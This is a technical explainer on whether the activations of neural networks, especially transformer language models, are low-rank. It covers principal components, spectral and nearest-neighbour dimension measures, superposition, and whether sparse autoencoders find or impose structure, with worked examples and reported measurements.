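# Low-rank structure in neural network activations and whether autoencoders reveal it

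## What low-rank activations and autoencoders are

A neural network processes data in layers. For each input, a layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Activations are low-rank when the points for many different inputs vary along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal code. Researchers fit autoencoders to the activations of other networks to learn how those activations are organised, and engineers use low rank to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need.

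Researchers study whether the activations of trained networks have low-rank structure, and how much. They also study whether an autoencoder finds this structure or introduces it.

### From a layer to an activation matrix

If we run n inputs through a network and record d numbers for each at one chosen place, we get a table with n rows and d columns, called the activation matrix. In a language model, each row usually stands for a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The table can be very large. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million rows of 4,096 numbers at each place they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

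It matters where in the network activations are measured. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's embedding (a learned vector that represents the token) and the outputs of all layers so far. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel, each of which forms a weighted mixture of vectors from the current and earlier positions, and a final matrix maps the results back to the width of the stream. An MLP layer works on each token separately, typically with a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and another matrix.

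Most studies record activations from the residual stream, the attention output (the vector that an attention layer adds to the stream) or the MLP output. Results for one do not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues estimated that the effective dimension is about 60% of the space for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

### Rank, centring and principal components

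Suppose a layer has three outputs, and four inputs give the activations below.

| Input | Activation | After centring | Coordinates along v₁, v₂, v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.1, −1.2, 10.2) | (2.1, 4.8, 4.2) | 6, 3, 0.3 |
| 2 | (8.9, −2.8, 5.8) | (5.9, 3.2, −0.2) | 6, −3, −0.3 |
| 3 | (−3.1, −8.8, 5.8) | (−6.1, −2.8, −0.2) | −6, 3, −0.3 |
| 4 | (1.1, −11.2, 2.2) | (−1.9, −5.2, −3.8) | −6, −3, 0.3 |

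Centring subtracts the average activation, here (3, −6, 6), from every row, so that the points are centred on the origin. The diagonal of the covariance matrix then holds the variance of each output (20.01, 17.04 and 8.04). The other entries measure how each pair of outputs varies together, and the entry for the first two outputs is 13.98.

The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example they are v₁ = (2, 2, 1)/3, v₂ = (−2, 1, 2)/3 and v₃ = (1, −2, 2)/3, with variances of 36, 9 and 0.09. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues. The first two account for 99.8% of the total variance, because all four points lie only 0.3 from a plane.

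The singular value decomposition gives the same directions. It factorises any matrix into orthogonal directions and non-negative stretching factors, called singular values. For the centred table, these are 12, 6 and 0.6. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of rows gives the variance along the matching component, so the variance along the first is 144/4 = 36. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, divide by the number of rows minus one, which doesn't change each component's share of the variance.

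The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so the centred table strictly has rank three. Setting the smallest singular value to zero gives the closest matrix of rank two, in which the centred vector for input 1 becomes (2, 5, 4). The total squared error is 0.36, the square of the discarded singular value. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) states the general theorem that keeping the r largest singular values gives the best approximation of rank r, with a total squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the rest. Real activation matrices contain noise and nearly always have full rank, so "low-rank" in this field means approximately low-rank. Researchers use several formulas to turn the list of singular values into one number of dimensions.

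Skipping the centring step can make low-rank activations look full-rank. The uncentred table has singular values of about 18, 12 and 6, and looks fully three-dimensional. The average activation in this example points along v₃, so the direction in which the points barely differ appears to be the strongest.

Real measurements can be just as concentrated. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, and two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. The first reflects the overall size of a tooth, and the second reflects an aspect of its shape.

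### Low rank in activations and in weights

Researchers also use the term "low-rank" to describe other parts of a network. Balzano and colleagues distinguish low rank in the weight matrices, in the small matrices added to adapt a trained network, in the gradients used in training, and in the activations.

Activations can have lower rank than weights, or the reverse. A layer that computes y = Wx may have a full-rank weight matrix W and still produce low-rank outputs, since inputs that lie in a plane give outputs that lie in a plane or a smaller space. Pretrained transformers tend towards this case. Sy, Cerisara and Illina (2024), in *Lillama*, a method for compressing language models, found that the activations of transformer layers were more low-rank than the weights. This affects how one should compress a layer. A method can look for the low-rank matrix M closest to W, or for the M that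 makes Mx closest to Wx on a sample of real inputs. In the second approach, M can be inaccurate in directions that the inputs never take. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) favours the second approach, on the ground that approximating W directly causes dramatic losses in performance at layers whose weights are not low-rank.

Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank activations, because the nonlinear function applied after them can raise the rank. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the points (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1), which lie on one line, into (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), which do not. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) reports the same effect in a trained network, where the values leaving the nonlinearity had full rank even though the values entering it had been cut to rank 100.

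### A flat subspace, a curved manifold or a sum of a few directions

"Low-dimensional" can mean different things when applied to activations. The simplest claim is that all the vectors, once centred, lie near a single flat subspace, like the plane in the example. The same few directions are then enough to approximate the activations for every input, and principal component analysis will find them.

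Another claim is that the vectors lie on a manifold, a surface that may be curved. A point on a circle needs only one coordinate, its angle, but the circle spans two linear dimensions, and a curve that keeps turning in new directions can span hundreds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity. The activations for days of the week formed a cycle, and those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to that of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which is some evidence that the arrangement affects the computation. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", because it is not yet known whether real activations satisfy the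 strict mathematical definition.

The sparse-sum claim is that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, which often has many more directions than the space has dimensions. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) presents this as a union of subspaces, one for each possible selection of directions. With 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space and three in use at a time, there are 161,700 such subspaces, each with at most three dimensions. Although each vector uses only a few directions, the activation matrix as a whole can have full rank, and principal components would show little sign of the structure.

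These descriptions can be combined. Bhalla and colleagues define an "additive mixture of manifolds", in which an activation is the sum of a few points, each from a different low-dimensional manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the sparse sum. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats principal components and sparse dictionaries as idealised starting points before moving on to distributions that no simple formula describes.

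*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) states that the attention outputs of pretrained transformers lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and supports this with the stable rank of activations inside the attention layers. Stable rank is computed from singular values, which measure only spread along linear directions. A low value is evidence that the activations are concentrated along a few linear directions, but it is weak evidence of a low-dimensional manifold, which could well have a high stable rank if it is strongly curved.

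### Superposition

The sparse sum is closely tied to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "is written in French". A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap with others. Reading one of these features also picks up traces of the features it overlaps with, which researchers call interference.

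Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

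Opposite pairs work because a ReLU can separate them by sign. A positive value along the line means one feature is active, a negative value means the other is, and the two interfere only when both are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two features in one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both as the features become rarer, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. The number of almost-perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for far more features that overlap only slightly.

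Superposition does not imply low rank. If a network spreads overlapping features over every available direction, its activations are full-rank. Low-rank activations leave some directions nearly unused, though features may still overlap in the rest. The demonstration also used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would generalise to real ones.

### Autoencoders

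An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns z into a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both to minimize a reconstruction loss, usually the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over the data. Without some restriction, the network could copy its input, and two methods are commonly used to prevent this.

A bottleneck autoencoder has a code with fewer entries than the input. Two numbers are enough for the four points above. The encoder can send input 1 to (6, 3), and the decoder computes 6v₁ + 3v₂ = (2, 5, 4) and adds the average back. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, training leads to the same subspace as principal components. Chen (2026) explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that with a nonlinear decoder, the reconstructions can lie on a curved surface.

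A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code wider than its input, but only a few entries of the code, its latents, are non-zero at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their TopK design computes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

where x has d entries, z has n entries, E is the n × d encoder matrix, D is the d × n decoder matrix and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is a decoder direction, the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction, so x̂ is the offset plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. The training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² alone.

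Earlier SAEs use a ReLU instead of TopK and add a loss penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z. The penalty encourages zeros, but it also shrinks the latents that should be active. TopK avoids this shrinkage and sets the number of active latents directly.

### Kinds of training

Supervised training reduces the gap between a network's output and a label supplied with the input, such as the word "dog" for a photograph of one. Self-supervised training takes its targets from the data itself, such as the next token of a text, a hidden patch of an image, or a second view of the same image. In reconstruction training, the target is the input.

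A typical study involves two networks. The first is the network under study, which is trained by any of these methods. Researchers then hold its weights fixed, record its activations and train the second network, an autoencoder, to reconstruct them. In some comparisons, the network under study is itself an autoencoder trained on images or other raw data.

### Structure found and structure imposed

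An autoencoder's design limits what it can output. A linear bottleneck with two latents returns points on a plane whatever the data look like, and a TopK SAE returns sums of at most k directions even if the activations follow a curve. A low reconstruction loss is therefore weak evidence that the latents match anything in the network. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, a "completely structure-less" SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible point.

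Other scores can mislead too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

In partial defense of SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues argue that if the reconstruction is good, the code must still contain the geometry of the activations, even when no single latent shows it. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether the latents divide up the geometry in a way that helps anyone understand the network.

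## How the dimension of activations is measured

Researchers need to measure low-rank structure independently of an autoencoder to judge whether the autoencoder has found it. Many compute one number from a spectrum, meaning either the singular values of the activation matrix or the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Others estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. A more direct test is to delete some directions from the activations and measure how much worse the network performs.

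### Measures computed from the spectrum

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the centred activation matrix, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is proportional to sᵢ².

The simplest measure is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, list other cut-off rules, such as counting the eigenvalues above a fixed fraction of the largest, or above the average. They warn that the result can be very sensitive to the chosen value.

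The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², needs no cut-off. It equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count. One additional tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007. It equals exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the proportions pᵢ, and each pᵢ is one value in the spectrum divided by the total. Entropy is highest when the proportions are equal, and K equal values give an effective rank of K. Stable rank is Σλᵢ / λ₁, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction.

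If the proportions come from the eigenvalues, the participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ² and the stable rank is 1/p₁. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the participation ratio cannot exceed the effective rank computed from the same proportions. The stable rank cannot exceed the participation ratio. The measures differ in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues, and they agree only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

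### A worked spectrum

Suppose activations vary in 101 directions, one with a singular value of 10 and a hundred with a singular value of 1. The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the first direction contributes 100 and the other hundred contribute 1 each. The total is 200, so the first direction holds half the variance.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
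| Effective rank, from singular values | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = sᵢ/Σs | 89 |
| Directions for 90% of the variance | smallest k with λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.9 Σλ | 81 |
| Participation formula, applied to singular values | (Σs)² / Σs² | 60.5 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ | 20 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 4.0 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / λ₁ | 2 |

The two effective ranks differ because squaring widens the gap between large and small values. The singular values add up to 110, so the proportions are 10/110 for the large direction and 1/110 for each of the others, which gives H = 4.49 and an effective rank of 89. With eigenvalues, the proportions are 1/2 and 1/200, which gives H = 3.00 and an effective rank of 20. Cut-off rules have the same problem. Only 1 eigenvalue is above 5% of the largest eigenvalue, but all 101 singular values are above 5% of the largest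 singular value.

Published work uses both conventions, sometimes under the same name. Wang and colleagues, whose estimates of 60% and 90% appeared in the previous section, normalised singular values. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure called RankMe from covariance eigenvalues, while *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) defines it from singular values. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies the participation formula to singular values, which gives the 60.5 in the table.

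Converting a published effective rank from one convention to the other requires the whole spectrum, but the rank computed from eigenvalues is never higher than the one computed from singular values. Wang and colleagues' 60% would therefore be lower if they had used eigenvalues.

### The power-law exponent

In many networks the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). On a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i, this is a straight line with slope −α. A larger α means that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If α is 2, the participation ratio is about 2.5 however wide the layer is. If α is 1, the ratio grows slowly with width and reaches about 48 for 4,096 dimensions.

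Li and colleagues report α alongside RankMe, partly because α does not depend on the layer's width, which caps effective rank. However, α is only meaningful if the line fits the spectrum. No value of α describes the spectrum in the worked example, which has one high point followed by a flat stretch. Mordacq and colleagues add that the power law breaks down when representations have collapsed into a few dimensions.

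Conventions for α also differ. Singular values fall with exponent α/2. Hadfield uses α for the tail exponent of the distribution from which the singular values come, so a larger α there means a flatter spectrum.

### Linear dimensions and coordinates

For points spaced evenly around a circle, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2, although the angle alone locates each point. The gap can be much larger. If t runs evenly from 0 to 2π, the curve

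(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

has a hundred equal eigenvalues. Every measure in the table except the 90% count gives 100, and that count gives 90, yet t alone still locates every point. Spectral measures cannot distinguish this curve from a shapeless cloud that fills a hundred dimensions.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension can find the dimension of a curved shape because they look at small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly straight and a surface is nearly flat. However, Binnie and colleagues point out that a one-dimensional curve that bends enough can pass through every point of any finite dataset. Strictly speaking, intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution behind the data, and researchers can estimate it only by assuming that the shape is not very contorted.

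### Estimates from neighbour distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) proposed the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. In d dimensions, a ball with 1/x the radius has x^(−d) of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−d), whatever the density. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only one in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

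The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute μ for each of the N points and sort the values from smallest to largest.
2. Take F = i/N, the share of ratios that are no larger than the i-th one.
3. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d.

Facco and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and estimated its dimension as 2.01. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outlying points, the estimate was only 6.05, because a few very large ratios changed the slope of the line. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this step part of the method.

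The maximum-likelihood estimator extends the idea to k neighbours. Let Tⱼ be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, treat the neighbours as scattered independently and with constant density, in which case ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) is on average 1/d. The estimate at one point is therefore the inverse of the average logarithm:

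d = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1.

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are ln 4 and ln 2, their average is 1.04, and the estimate is its reciprocal, 0.96. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points and over every k from 10 to 20. For 698 pictures of an artificial face that varied in lighting and in two viewing angles, their estimate was 4.3. They considered a dimension of about 4 reasonable because describing flat pictures of a turning head takes more than the three coordinates that generated them.

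A third estimator uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. If we add points along a curve of fixed length, the links get shorter but their total length barely changes. On a surface, the total grows as the square root of the number of points n, and in d dimensions it grows as n^((d−1)/d). Mordacq and colleagues take this result from Costa and Hero. They draw random subsamples of increasing size, compute the length of the tree for each, and fit a line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of n. A slope of m gives a dimension of 1/(1 − m), so a slope of 0 means one dimension and a slope of 1/2 means two. Estimating a high dimension requires an accurate slope, because 0.95 corresponds to 20 dimensions and 0.96 to 25.

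### Where the estimators fail

Mordacq and colleagues compared the estimators on up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1. As they added points, the tree estimate approached 1, the TwoNN estimate diverged to infinity, and the maximum likelihood estimate did not converge to 1.

The even spacing explains both failures. For a point in the middle of the helix, the two nearest neighbours, one on each side, are equally far away, so μ is 1, ln μ is 0, and the fitted line becomes vertical. For maximum likelihood with k = 10, the neighbour distances are in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 2, up to 5, 5, which gives an estimate of about 1.4. Adding points shrinks all the distances by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same.

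The helix violates TwoNN's assumption that points fall independently. Curvature doesn't explain the failure, since TwoNN worked well on the Swiss roll, which is curved but was randomly sampled. Mordacq and colleagues argue that self-supervised training also violates the assumption, because its objectives make the positions of data points depend on one another. Real representations are unlikely to be as regular as the helix, so the example shows that TwoNN can fail, but not how large its error is in practice.

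A more common problem is underestimation in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, half of all TwoNN ratios lie between 1 and 1.007, and a reliable estimate needs many points in a very small region. Levina and Bickel found that every method they tried underestimated the dimension of high-dimensional spheres. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports the same problem for TwoNN and a related method, GriDE, while its own estimator recovered the correct dimension. Estimates from every method tested in the paper rose as noise increased.

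Noise also makes the estimate depend on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave 2. Larger subsamples gave higher values because the neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend repeating the estimate at many sample sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. Such a range may not exist if the surface is strongly curved. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma, since neighbourhoods small enough to be nearly flat are dominated by noise.

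Intrinsic dimension can be larger than linear dimension. For an elongated cloud of 1,000 points in a plane, Hadfield obtained 1.94 from TwoNN and 1.51 from the participation formula. Close up, the cloud extends in two directions, but most of its overall variance lies along one of them. A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is therefore only rough evidence about curvature. Elongation can hide curvature by lowering the spectral measure, and the underestimation described above can make flat data look curved.

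### Problems with the data

Suppose activations spread evenly over a hundred directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The participation ratio is then 100. Several common features of real data would change this spectrum into the one from the worked example and reduce the ratio to about 4.

Failing to subtract the average activation can distort the measured dimension. If the average has length 10 and points outside the hundred directions, it adds a value of 100 to the spectrum. Leaving the average in made activations look higher-dimensional than they were in the previous section's example, but it can also make them look lower-dimensional. Researchers also need to state which average they subtracted. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting the mean of each column from subtracting the mean of each row, and the two generally give different dimensions.

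A single output with a standard deviation of 10 would have the same effect as the mean. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would raise the participation ratio to 101, but it would also magnify outputs that hardly vary and may contain only noise.

Differences in the length of token vectors also affect the measured dimension. Typical vectors in this example have length 10. If one vector in 10,000 is a hundred times longer and points in a new direction, it adds a variance of 100. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Another remedy is to rescale every vector to the same length, but this discards whatever information the length carries.

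Too few samples usually make the dimension look too low, since N points always fit in a flat space of N − 1 dimensions. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio of P inputs and Q recorded outputs, on the assumptions that P, Q and the true value are large and that the rows have similar lengths, as do the columns:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

The Q term applies when the recorded outputs are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. If we record the whole layer, only the P term applies, and we would measure a true dimension of 100 as 50 with 100 inputs and as 91 with 1,000.

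The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio can each be written as an average over products of entries of the activation matrix. Products that use the same row or column twice cause the bias, so the corrected estimate excludes them. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers a table in which each row is a token's activation averaged over several contexts. Noise in these averages adds about the same variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio, while the uneven spread of sample eigenvalues lowers it. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between the halves, so that independent errors cancel.

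With current language models, researchers can often collect enough tokens to make sampling error negligible. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank on five separate samples of 10 million tokens and found a mean of 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

A large sample doesn't help if the text is narrow. The same researchers measured the residual stream in the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. Its effective rank was 3,140 on a broad collection of Chinese text but 2,000 on code. The measured dimension therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

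### Measuring the effect on the network

None of these measures shows whether the network uses a direction, because a direction's variance may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. To test this effect, researchers can keep only some components, run the rest of the network on the reduced activations, and measure the loss.

Wang and colleagues replace the activations at one place in a language model with their projection onto the first n singular directions. They also run the model with those activations set to zero, and calculate

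fraction of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_n) / (L_zero − L_original)

where each L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the original loss is 2.0, zeroing raises it to 6.0 and keeping n components gives 2.04, the fraction is 3.96/4, or 99%. The smallest n that reaches 99% is a functional measure of dimension.

The score depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing had raised the loss to 10.0, a reduced model with a loss of 2.08 would also score 99%, despite twice the increase in loss, so the increase itself is worth reporting too. The test also keeps directions in order of variance, so an important direction with low variance makes n large even if the network doesn't need most of the directions ranked above it.

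Li and colleagues tested how well variance predicts importance in the final-layer representations of six language models, using SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% correctly with its representations intact. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced its accuracy to 15.5%, and keeping only the top fifty reduced it to 30.8%. Removing the top ten left accuracy at 96.6%. The other five models showed the same pattern. On this task, the ten directions that do most to lower the participation ratio were neither sufficient nor necessary for high accuracy.

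## How low-rank the activations of trained networks are

In most language models that researchers have measured, activations spread over most of the available directions. Attention outputs are more concentrated, but still need well over a thousand directions in a layer 4,096 wide. Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far lower, usually below 40, though recent work disputes what those estimates measure.

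### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Wang and colleagues took their main measurements from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using text from SlimPajama, an English collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other material. They repeated the analysis on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. The table gives the effective rank in middle layers, computed from singular values, as a share of the layer's width.

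| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SlimPajama | 4,096 | 61% | about 90% | 88% |
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 768 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 768 | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 58% | 87% | 77% |
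| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs have a lower rank than MLP outputs in all seven rows and a lower rank than the residual stream in five. The exceptions are Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on code, where the residual stream has the lowest rank. The 90% figure for the residual stream therefore fits Llama-3.1-8B well but does not hold for every transformer. A few extremely strong directions could lower the effective rank this much even if the rest of the spectrum were flat.

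"Low-rank" is also a relative term here. An effective rank of 60% in a layer 4,096 wide is still about 2,450 dimensions.

The spectrum shows the same contrast. In Llama-3.1-8B, 74.7% of the attention output's singular values exceed 1% of the largest one, compared with all of them in the MLP output and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues chose 1% because it is roughly the precision of bfloat16, a number format common in language models. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so about a thousand directions of the attention output each have less than a ten-thousandth of the variance of the strongest direction.

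Wang and colleagues also counted the singular directions needed to recover 99% of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of the directions (about 1,600), while MLP outputs needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9% (nearly 4,000 each).

The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain this gap. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything that earlier layers have computed, while setting one attention output to zero leaves the rest of the stream intact. Zeroing the residual stream should therefore raise the loss much more. Allowing 1% of that increase should then be a looser standard, yet the residual stream still needs more directions to meet it.

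By this test, the effective rank is too high an estimate for attention outputs and slightly too low for the other two. The low rank of attention outputs also matters for sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues found have more dead latents when trained on lower-rank activations.

### The role of the output projection matrix

The output of an attention layer can be written as O = ZW. Each row of Z contains the outputs of all the heads for one token, side by side, and the output projection matrix W maps them back to the residual stream. The low rank of O could come from either Z or W.

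To separate the two, Wang and colleagues write the variance of O along any unit vector e as a product:

variance of O along e = (variance of Z along v) × ‖We‖²

Here v is the unit vector in the direction of We. It gives the combination of head outputs that determines how far O extends along e. The first factor measures how much this combination varies, and the second measures how strongly W stretches or shrinks it. If the head outputs have a variance of 4 along v but ‖We‖ is 0.1, the variance of O along e is only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

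The spectrum of O closely follows the contribution of the head outputs in the strongest directions. Its steep fall in the weakest directions comes mainly from the projection matrix W. The head outputs are therefore already somewhat concentrated, and W compresses them further.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the low rank comes from overlap between attention heads. Each of the 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B can write to at most 128 dimensions, so together they can fill all 4,096 only if their subspaces don't overlap. This explanation is plausible, but the decomposition doesn't test it, because it treats W as a whole and doesn't measure the overlap between heads.

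The pattern appears in models with and without grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, and in models that encode token positions in different ways, so it does not seem to depend on one design choice.

### Changes with depth

In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank of the attention output rises slowly through the network. Wang and colleagues measured 2,351 in layer 7, 2,506 in layer 15 and 2,654 in layer 23. The rank of the residual stream barely changed over the same layers, at 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634.

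Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the effective rank of the residual stream at every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 16 million tokens from six kinds of text. The effective rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, peaked, and then stayed about constant. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it dipped in the middle of the network by about 80 dimensions, or about 5% of the stream's width of 1,536. They do not state whether they normalised singular values or eigenvalues to calculate effective rank, so the shape of their curves is more informative than the height.

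They used a separate measurement to locate the end of the rise. At each layer they trained a linear correction, called a lens, that lets the model's final readout predict the next token from the residual stream at that depth. They then found the directions on which each lens acts most strongly and compared them between neighbouring layers. On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed high for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. The rank of the residual stream peaked near where the similarity stopped rising. In deeper models, most of the additional layers were in the middle stretch, where the rank was already stable (about 90% of them in Qwen2.5 and 60% in OLMo 2).

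In all eight models, the effective rank of the updates that layers add to the stream was highest in the middle layers. In seven of the eight, it fell in the last layers, while the updates became up to ten times longer. The last layers therefore make large changes in relatively few directions. The rank of the stream itself remained roughly constant. Lombardo and colleagues summarise this as a concentration of rank at the end of the network, but their layer-by-layer results show the concentration only in the updates.

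### Variance as a guide to importance

All these ranks are based on variance, and the SciQ test by Li and colleagues in the previous section casts doubt on variance as a measure of importance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of the six models after keeping or removing the strongest directions of the final layer.

| Model | Intact | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
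|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6 | 23.2 | 32.4 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6 | 20.2 | 32.7 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3 | 19.9 | 32.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0 | 15.5 | 30.8 | 96.6 | 97.0 |

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. With only the top ten directions, every model scored below 25%. With only the top fifty, accuracy was just 6 to 8 points above chance. Removing the same fifty directions never lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and two models improved slightly.

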